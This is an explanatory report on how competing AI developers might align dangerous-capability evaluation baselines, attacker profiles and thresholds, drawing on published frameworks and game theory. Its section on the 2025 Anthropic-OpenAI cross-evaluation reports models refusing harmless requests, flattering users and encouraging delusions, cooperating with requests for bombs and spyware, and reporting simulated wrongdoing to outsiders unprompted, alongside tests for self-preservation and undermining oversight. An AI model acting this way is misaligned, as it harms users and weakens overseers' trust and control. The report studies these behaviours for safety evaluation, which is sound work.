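# How competing AI developers can agree on shared evaluation assumptions and baselines

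## What do rival developers have to agree on before their evaluations can be compared?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations on new models. These are structured tests of whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could contribute to severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. The results feed into the developers' published safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, delay or stop. Many of these promises are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy biological weapons, the developer will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time.

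Each company writes its own framework and often relies on its own internal tests. When one company announces that its model has crossed a threshold and another announces that its model has not, an outsider can't easily tell whether the models differ or only the tests do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that if one company adopts trigger conditions that are weaker or harder to check, the others face pressure to match it.

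### From threat scenario to decision

Such tests start with a threat scenario, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers. Testers and outside experts write down who the attacker is, what resources the attacker has, and how the attack would lead to severe harm. For example, the attacker might be someone with little training in biology who wants to produce a known pathogen.

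Testers cannot lawfully or safely let volunteers try this, so they pick a stand-in task. The least resource-intensive option, which takes days, is to compare the new model on a set of benchmark questions with one they have already judged safe enough to release. They can also test for a single skill that experts believe holds attackers back, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol. The most realistic option is to have people attempt a long stretch of the scenario using harmless substitutes, some with the model and some without. This takes so many resources that developers may not be able to do it for every model.

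Developers must also agree on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computing or further training. The effort needed depends on the attacker in the scenario. A well-resourced group might remove a model's safety restrictions altogether, while an amateur would rely on publicly known tricks for getting around them. Some developers keep a testing-only version of the model that refuses less, because a refusal can hide an ability.

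The test then yields a score, perhaps the share of questions the model answers correctly or the share of volunteers who finish the task. A score means little until testers compare it with a baseline, which might be people without the model, human experts or an earlier model. If people are doing the task, uplift is how much the model improves their performance. Someone then has to judge whether the result reaches the threshold and decide what to do about it. According to the Forum, most developers keep the assessment team separate from the team that builds the model, and some also give the final decision to people who did not run the tests.

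### An invented example

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles novices' success rate at a laboratory task, and in a trial, 30% of novices who use its new model succeed. Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Success in that group | Success with the new model | Ratio | Threshold (ratio of 2) |
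|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with no internet | 10% | 30% | 3 | Crossed |
| Novices with internet | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | Not crossed |
| Novices with an older public model | 27% | 30% | 1.1 | Not crossed |

Three developers could each choose a different row, report it honestly, and publish conflicting conclusions about the same model. Existing frameworks allow this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found nearly the same core threshold across its members' frameworks, but some frameworks measured against the tools or online resources of a fixed year and others against what is publicly available now.

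The baseline in the last row would also allow seven releases in a row to more than double novices' success without any of them crossing the threshold, if each improved on the one before by the same ratio of 30 to 27. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, in which each model looks safe next to the last while the total risk keeps growing. A fixed baseline avoids this, though the Forum worries that it may become unrealistic as the tools available to everyone improve.

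Doubling the success rate is also an odd threshold for skilled people. If trained biologists succeed 60% of the time unaided, even a model that brought them to 100% would give a ratio of only 1.7. So the choice of attacker, which looks like a background detail, can make the threshold impossible for any model to cross.

### What the parties can agree on separately

In the example, the developers disagree only about the baseline. They could settle that and still disagree about the facts, the measurement procedure, the scenario inputs, the threshold, or what should happen when a model crosses it. These disagreements need to be separated because they have different remedies. Repeating a test may settle a disagreement about what a model can do, but not one about how much risk is too much.

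Developers can agree on the facts without agreeing on what to do about them, as two releases of April 2026 compared by Anterola and colleagues show. In The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattack ability, classed GPT-5.5 as having reached it, and introduced safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's framework had no such threshold at the time, so the higher score triggered no requirements under it, and any precautions Anthropic took were voluntary. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards whenever a model completes the full attack even once within a fixed computing budget. Both models would have met that condition.

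The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, first reported 3 completions in 10 for Mythos Preview, and the figure of 6 came later. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the institute tested two versions of the model, the second newer than the first. The name "Mythos Preview" covered both, so companies comparing results have to specify which version they mean.

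The measurement procedure covers how testers obtain a score, including the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far larger budgets than usual, counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Average scores rose by 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, when the budget went from 64,000 tokens to 5 million, and by 11.7 points on the mathematics test FrontierMath when it went from 1 million to 10 million. On a medical test and a software engineering test, scores rose by about 0.3 points with the extra budget.

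A fixed adjustment could not correct for this afterwards, because the gain depends on the test and varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at matched budgets. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that on certain tasks differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. In the invented example, if better tools raised success from 30% to 42%, the ratio against novices with internet would rise from 1.5 to 2.1, and the verdict would flip even though the model and baseline stayed the same.

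Developers also have to agree on whether to test a model before or after adding safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that companies rarely do both. A score from before safeguards are added shows what someone who stole the model might get out of it, while a later score is closer to what an ordinary user could get. Readers would learn very little from comparing one company's pre-safeguard score with another's post-safeguard score.

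Scenario inputs are assumptions about the setting, such as the attacker's skill, budget and time. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) observes that companies' thresholds often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. These inputs are hard to settle by experiment, because testing the model more thoroughly does little to show who will attack or how long they will persist. OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from a model's help to a weapon. Developers may therefore have to stipulate these inputs.

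The threshold is partly a judgement about how much danger to tolerate. Developers mostly express it in words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this leaves each of them to decide what counts. Someone who thought a 50% improvement significant could accept every number in the table and still say that the model in the example had crossed the threshold in the second row as well as the first.

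### Using an assumption without believing it

A shared assumption is a premise that all parties use in testing or forecasting, whether or not they all believe it. For example, one developer may expect attackers to have today's public models, while another may think those models are useless to a novice. Both can still run a test that uses novices with internet access and no AI as the baseline, publish the result, and add a second result using the baseline they prefer.

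Companies already act on assumptions they have not confirmed. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 while saying, in *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, that it had not yet determined whether the model required them. Similarly, OpenAI treated a version of GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though the *GPT-5* system card says the company did not have definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI no longer needed the assumption for a later biology model, because the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card reports that the model's evaluations met the High threshold but not the next one, Critical.

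These precedents have limited use here because each company was deciding about its own model, and each chose the cautious side. An assumption that rivals adopt together may make one of them look worse than the other, which is harder to accept. A shared assumption can also be wrong. If every developer compared its model with novices who had no internet access, the results would be comparable, but they would all overstate how much the models help attackers who do have it.

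### Who the parties are and what they have at stake

A high result on its own model usually means expense for a developer, while a low result clears the way to release. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that safeguards can be costly and slow to build, and that companies may fear losing ground to rivals who do without them. But they also point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, that early safeguards can put a company ahead of future regulation, and that a good record protects it if something goes wrong. A company could lose these benefits if a low result later proved mistaken.

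A developer also has a stake in its rivals' results. Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor's model has crossed a threshold without comparable protection, on the reasoning that relaxing them would then add little risk. Finding that a competitor has crossed the threshold can therefore lower the company's costs, which gives it a motive to interpret the evidence that way.

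Independent evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute do not sell the models they test, so their main interest is in being right. They would lose credibility with developers if they raised a false alarm, and with everyone else if they missed a danger. They also tend to depend on developers for early access, as the institute did when Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview for testing. That dependence might make an evaluator reluctant to insist on a marginal finding, though nothing in the April results suggests that this happened.

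Governments have security to protect and often an industry to promote. A high result warns them of a threat but also strengthens the case for regulation, which may slow their own companies. A low result eases that conflict but leaves them exposed to the threat if it is wrong. Governments also differ in how they approach regulation. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* contrasts the approaches of the European Union and China with the tools that the United States and some other countries prefer because they think these better promote innovation. It still finds growing agreement across jurisdictions that current evaluations fall short, partly because they often fail to predict how models perform in the real world.

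### How a forecast uses the same inputs

A forecast of harm needs the inputs of an evaluation and others that no test of a model can supply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) lays out six steps. The forecaster defines attack scenarios, breaks each into quantities that someone can estimate, estimates the risk without AI, chooses test scores that track the relevant ability, asks experts how much a given score would change each quantity, and combines the answers into a probability of harm. At its simplest, expected yearly harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. The model's contribution is that product with the model minus the same product without it, so the forecast depends directly on the baseline. In the earlier invented example, with 100 attempts a year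 whether or not the model exists, the model adds 20 successes compared with novices who have no internet, 10 compared with novices who have internet and 3 compared with users of the older model. The forecast therefore changes nearly sevenfold with the choice of comparison group. The values of N and h have to come from outside the evaluation, and they can be just as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start their cyber forecast from an estimate that cybercrime without AI does $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and all their dollar results rise or fall in proportion to that figure. Murray and colleagues see an advantage in writing such numbers down, because two forecasters who both expect a "significant" increase may have quite different quantities in mind, and readers can see from the numbers where they disagree.

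## How far apart are developers' assumptions, and what have they already agreed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published the level of biological and chemical ability at which they will strengthen their safeguards, so this is a convenient domain for comparing their assumptions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is in version 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when it wrote in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack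 ability.

### The biological and chemical thresholds

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI can "significantly help" people make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | AI gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | AI gives "uplift in reference scenarios" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Assumed attacker | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
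| Baseline | No stated baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No generative AI, with no date given |
| What triggers testing | A report every three to six months, and the release of a significantly more capable model | Any deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold not covered by existing safeguards | The first external release of a new frontier model, and some later versions |
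| If a rival takes more risk | May weigh this in deciding to proceed, with extra disclosure and approval | May lower its safeguards on three conditions | May count it when judging how much risk its own release adds |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly the same attacker, defined by education, while Google defines the attacker by resources. A trained virologist working alone on a small budget fits Google's description but has more than the basic background the other two companies assume. A wealthy group of beginners fits OpenAI's description but perhaps not Google's. A trial that recruited undergraduates would therefore test OpenAI's threshold fairly directly but Google's only partly.

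The baselines differ in a less obvious way. OpenAI's hypothetical novice has the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google's can be read as having everything available today, including laboratory protocols and services that have appeared since 2021, except generative AI. That gap is probably small for now, but it will widen as other tools improve. Anthropic's omission matters more, because it doesn't say whether its student already has a public chatbot.

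Anthropic's baseline for its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, is a hypothetical world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so a model counts only for what it adds to those. The row above in the company's table gives no date for the comparison.

The companies' other thresholds are further apart. Anthropic's covers a model that a well-resourced team could use in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to make a weapon whose consequences might match or exceed those of COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Google has no higher level in this domain, but it has added a lower one for attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". A "second" threshold therefore means something different at each company.

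The consequences differ too. OpenAI commits to halting further development at its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses.

The wording matters mainly for models near the basic threshold, where a company has to decide whether to pay for stronger safeguards. A model that turned most students into competent weapon makers would cross that threshold on any reading.

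### When and how hard each company tests

OpenAI's trigger for an assessment is the widest. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, significant agents that only its own staff use, and changes in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. Google does a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

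Anthropic's risk reports follow a regular schedule and cover all the models it has released. It also publishes a separate analysis when a new release is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only its staff use, it allows itself 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic and Google both measure change from the last model they assessed, rather than simply the last one they released, which guards against the series of small steps described earlier.

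The companies describe elicitation in similar words and give no figures. OpenAI aims for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", using a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best available software around it. OpenAI also treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google tries to apply "appropriate" supporting software and computing power. Two companies could follow these descriptions in good faith with budgets that differ a hundredfold.

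Anthropic's original policy set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation and required a sixfold safety buffer between tests and thresholds. In October 2024 it dropped both, explaining that specific methods may become outdated and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. The same update required a comprehensive assessment after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a combined measure of computing power and better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The current version has no such rule. Rivals could have compared or copied these numbers, but Anthropic's concern about outdated methods would apply to any shared number that nobody was responsible for updating.

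### What a company may do if a rival is less careful

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. If two companies had this rule, neither could use it to undercut the other, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. The rule offers less protection against a company that does not have it.

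Google includes the same consideration in its ordinary risk assessment. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It does not attach OpenAI's conditions to this reasoning, so an outsider might not learn that a rival's weak safeguards had influenced a decision.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now keeps one list of measures it expects to take regardless of its rivals and another of measures the whole industry should take, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, it must explain in its risk report how its abilities and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays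 a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

Anthropic also commits to delaying its work in two cases that depend on its competitors, but only once its models can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their precautions and delay its own work until it has done so. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to that level, it will delay as needed until it can make such an argument itself.

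All these clauses depend on knowing what a competitor's model can do and how well the competitor protects it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. OpenAI would have the same difficulty rigorously confirming that a Google model had reached High, a level Google does not use. So the companies need comparable evaluations even to carry out the policies they have already written.

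### What the Frontier Model Forum has settled

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 papers have given developers a shared sequence of steps, from threat scenario to decision, and shared names for the types of tests. The Forum also found that its members' core biological thresholds are nearly the same, and the wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's basic thresholds supports this.

Agreement on the broad outline extends beyond the Forum. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies and treats capability thresholds as a shared element. Such comparisons go out of date quickly, and Anthropic and Google have both replaced the policy versions it lists.

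But two members could follow all of the Forum's advice and still publish conflicting verdicts, as in the invented novice trial, because each company still chooses its own baseline, type of test and meaning of "significant". Thanks to the Forum's work, anyone trying to build a shared baseline doesn't need to argue about what the parts of an evaluation are, but still has to negotiate nearly all of the numbers.

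### Describing the attacker in full

One missing specification is who the attacker is. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often leave this implicit or describe it inconsistently, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Each attribute has several tiers, which Zhang draws from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Developers would fix the profile before running the evaluation, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial so that they can't adjust it to suit the results.

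The companies' basic thresholds look sparse compared with this list. OpenAI and Anthropic specify the attacker's knowledge but hardly anything about money. Google specifies resources and leaves the rest to its reference scenarios. None of the three thresholds includes a time horizon, although a novice may succeed in a year but not in a weekend. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is more detailed, giving the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from leading universities.

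A single company's description of the attacker can also change over time. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop weapons. In February 2026, as Zhang recounts, it acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could assist such programmes. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May to "better track the threat model of concern", and the current text refers to the well-resourced team and the scarce specialist. The February finding does not show whether Claude Opus 4.6 would cross the current threshold.

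Zhang argues from existing literature and reports no experiment in which two teams tested the same model, assumed different attackers, and reached different verdicts. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run and would show which of the six attributes matter enough to standardise. That would be useful because the full scheme is unwieldy. Even with only three tiers per attribute, there would be 729 possible attackers (3⁶), so developers would still have to agree on a handful to test.

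### Two measures of AI's part in AI research

The three companies also have thresholds for models that speed up AI research. Each company is both the developer and the main user of such a model, so it can measure the effect on its own staff, but the thresholds are still hard to compare.

Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of AI progress as "dramatic acceleration" if the automation of research is a plausible cause. In its example, a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying the scale of a model's training by 9, so a year at double the rate is equivalent to multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9). In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress from slowing. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is one model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google refers to progress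 "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no multiple. If automation tripled the pace of progress across the industry, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's test, and Google would have to judge whether the acceleration was substantial.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their AI development work their models were doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a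 general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes close collaboration between people and AI, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based the measure on internal records, including Slack messages.

*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

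The figures of 46% for OpenAI's agents and 26% for Claude do not show which is ahead. Claude's 26% is a share of all the research work Anthropic measured, including work that people did themselves. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents. Suppose two laboratories each have 100 tasks of equal length. One gives 20 to agents, which complete 10. The other gives 80 to agents, which complete 32. The first laboratory's agents have the higher success rate, 50% against 40%, but they have done 10% of its work, while the second's have done 32%.

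A success rate can also change without any change to the model. If the second laboratory stopped delegating 40 tasks of which its agents had completed only 4, the agents' success rate would rise from 40% to 70%, while their share of the work would fall to 28%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

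The companies also count different things as AI doing the work. Anthropic's AL4 allows human supervision, whereas OpenAI's figure covers tasks that agents complete on their own. Some of the work in Anthropic's 26% might therefore not count as a success at OpenAI. Anthropic itself says that laboratories have no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

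Other figures from the two companies have the same problem.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in research | Claude led 26% of the work in August | Agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks in October |
| Use of agents | About 30,000 working at once on its most-used internal platform | 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day |
| Effort on safety | About 6% of research computing power in one week of July | 77% more documented workweeks in September than in January |

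The last row compares a share of computing power with a growth rate in staff time. OpenAI's staff could have increased their safety work by 77% from a large base or a tiny one, and in either case the figure doesn't measure how much computing power OpenAI used.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving, which is what the thresholds concern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that OpenAI's counts of research activity alone don't establish faster scientific progress. Agents may finish many routine tasks while a shortage of something else, such as computing power or good ideas, holds up the research. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they identified as central to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's survey of 28 researchers comes closer to measuring one of its thresholds. Its High level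 for self-improvement is equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Infobae reports that 27 of the 28 preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus a mid-career engineer's help. This is strong evidence of their preference, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce.

Much of what a common measure needs already exists. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale of autonomy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI has used another Epoch AI framework to sort its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. If both companies reported the level of autonomy in each phase for the same month, along with the success rate and the share of tasks delegated, readers could compare the companies much more reliably.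 The companies would still have to agree on who assigns the ratings, and an outside rater would need access to records that both have reason to keep private.

### The cross-evaluation of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal alignment evaluations on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. The evaluations mostly measured how models tend to behave rather than what they can do. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise.

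Anthropic tested two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two trained to reason at length before answering, o3 and o4-mini. It ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tests looked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety evaluations and oversight. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside the model and would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and a user of ChatGPT or the Claude app might have met more resistance.

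For the most labour-intensive part, a version of Claude Opus 4 played the user and invented the situations, starting from 250 prompts. For the tests of misuse, it held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model and another 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model then scored the transcripts, which did not reveal the model being tested except in rare cases where that model identified itself.

Anthropic found no model "egregiously misaligned", but saw some concerning behaviour from all of them. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, although o4-mini did worse than o3 on many measures in the simulated conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with clearly harmful requests, including for help with drugs, bombs and spyware, and a simple direct request was often enough. Claude Opus 4 sometimes cooperated too, but it usually took a more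 elaborate pretext. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

The order changed on other measures. Sycophancy was a problem to some degree in every model except o3, and the more extreme form, in which a model came to encourage a user's apparent delusions, was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models occasionally reported simulated wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, and Claude Opus 4 did so slightly more than the rest.

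Bowman and colleagues reported broad impressions rather than precise comparisons between the two companies' models, partly because they had more access to Claude and more experience with it. They left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because their tools did not work with it. They also had to drop any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning. They warn that the absolute scores have no meaning because they depend heavily on which situations a fairly arbitrary set of prompts happened to produce. OpenAI's parallel report also says it does not offer an exact comparison, for similar reasons of access and familiarity.

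Anthropic also ran its own models with extended reasoning switched off, while o3 and o4-mini were reasoning models by design. Anthropic's model acted as both examiner and judge, which might have favoured Claude. The results show little sign of that, since OpenAI's o3 did best overall.

The two companies had agreed on access, on relaxing some filters and on exchanging results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. They did not agree on a common set of tests, scoring method or threshold for unacceptable results. The exercise therefore shows that rivals can examine each other's models and publish unflattering findings about themselves, but not whether they could agree on a measurement that one of them would have to act on.

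### Talks on a binding agreement

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding version of their cross-testing arrangement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) relays the terms from a report by The Information. Each company would access the other's commercial models through the ordinary developer interface, look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and keep none of the other's data from the tests. As of 22 September, the companies had not finalised the agreement, and its details could still change.

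A binding contract would make testing less dependent on goodwill, which might matter most when a company expected bad results. But the reported terms cover access and data, not common tests, baselines or attacker profiles, or whether the companies would relax their filters again. Because the terms apply to commercial models, testing would also come after the developer had judged whether its model crosses a threshold and decided to release it. In the same week, OpenAI called for international standards that would include common measures of progress towards self-improving AI, which would more directly address the mismatch between its research figures and Anthropic's.

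## Why do opposed interests make it hard to agree on facts?

Opposed interests make it hard to agree on facts mainly because they give each side a reason to doubt what the other reports. OpenAI and Anthropic can want different things from a test and still believe the same things about its result. A company that would lose money if its model turned out to be dangerous may want to know the truth as much as its rivals do. Game theorists have studied this source of distrust among sellers and buyers, experts and clients, and firms on standards committees, and much of what they found applies to AI developers.

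### Honest parties who start from the same beliefs

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give an event the same probability if two conditions hold, even if they have seen quite different evidence. The first is that they have the same prior, which is the probability they give the event before seeing any evidence. The second is that their posteriors, the probabilities they reach after seeing their evidence, are common knowledge, meaning that both people know the two figures, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

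The proof is an averaging argument. Suppose the two people commonly know that the first person assigns the event a probability of 70%. Then the first person would assign it 70% given any private evidence consistent with their common knowledge. The average over all that evidence is also 70%, so this is the event's probability given their common knowledge alone. By the same reasoning, the second person's figure is also the event's probability given their common knowledge. Because the two share a prior, their figures must be equal.

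Aumann illustrates the result with a coin. Two people start out considering every possible bias of the coin equally likely, and each makes one private toss. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, the first estimates a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss and the second estimates 1/3. When they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Now suppose each makes four tosses, one sees three heads and the other three tails, and neither knows how many tosses the other made. Their figures are again 2/3 and 1/3, but this time each may give more weight to its own tosses, because the other's figure might come from a single toss. They would have to revise, exchange new figures and revise again until the figures matched. Two laboratories that exchanged only their probabilities of danger would have the same difficulty, since one figure might come from a weekend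 of testing and the other from a six-month trial. They would converge faster if they also exchanged the number of attempts and the computing budget.

Rivals fail Aumann's conditions in several ways. He says that two people who trust each other make their posteriors common knowledge by telling each other what they are, but a company that suspects its rival of distorting its posterior lacks that trust. Even if each person knows the other's true posterior, they can still disagree. In Aumann's example, one person's posterior is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows both. Their disagreement can persist because the second person is unsure whether the first knows that the second's posterior is 1/3.

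The companies may also have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who had always received the same information would have no basis for different probabilities. Aumann concedes that people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily", which could count against Harsanyi's view, but he suggests they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. He also reports the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information. Developers find high results on their own models unpleasant, so their interests might distort what they believe as well as what they report.

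### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed party can credibly communicate through cheap talk to someone who has to act on the information. They found that the informed party reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later corrected errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

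Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer knows the figure but a regulator doesn't. The regulator wants to estimate the risk correctly, while the developer wants the estimate to be 0.1 too low. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the regulator's estimate and the one that side wants.

No exact figure would be credible. If the regulator believed whatever it heard, a developer with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. If it added 0.1 to each report to correct for this, the developer would report 0.4.

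The developer can, however, credibly report whether the risk is above or below some cutoff, c. If it reports "below", the regulator's best judgement is the middle of that range, c/2. If it reports "above", the best judgement is (1 + c)/2. A developer whose risk is exactly c must be indifferent between the two reports, because otherwise developers just to one side of the cutoff would gain by switching. That developer wants a judgement of c − 0.1, so this has to lie halfway between the two judgements on offer:

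c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

The solution is c = 0.7. The regulator therefore estimates the risk at 0.35 when it hears "below 0.7" and at 0.85 when it hears "above 0.7". A developer whose risk is 0.65 wants the regulator to estimate 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it reports "below". If its risk is 0.75, it wants an estimate of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it reports "above" even though it wants the regulator to underestimate the risk.

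For a bias of b, the cutoff is 0.5 + 2b. At a bias of 0.25 the cutoff reaches 1, so the "above" range disappears and the developer can't credibly communicate anything. A smaller bias allows finer reports. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* that neighbouring ranges differ in length by 4b. With a bias of 0.1, each range would have to be 0.4 shorter than the one below it, so three ranges can't fit between 0 and 1. Three fit only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven.

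The alarming report, "above 0.7", is also more precise, because it narrows the risk to a range less than half as wide as "below 0.7" does (0.3 versus 0.7). A regulator can learn more when a developer admits danger than when it offers reassurance, because the developer would have preferred not to admit it.

The developer is also worse off because it lacks credibility. Averaged over all the possible risks, its loss is about 0.093 if it communicates nothing, 0.041 with the two reports, and 0.01 if the regulator always learns the exact figure. The developer would therefore gain by committing, before it knows the result, to reveal whatever it finds. Once it knows the result, it would often be tempted to back out. It could guard against this by letting an outside evaluator run the test and report directly to the regulator.

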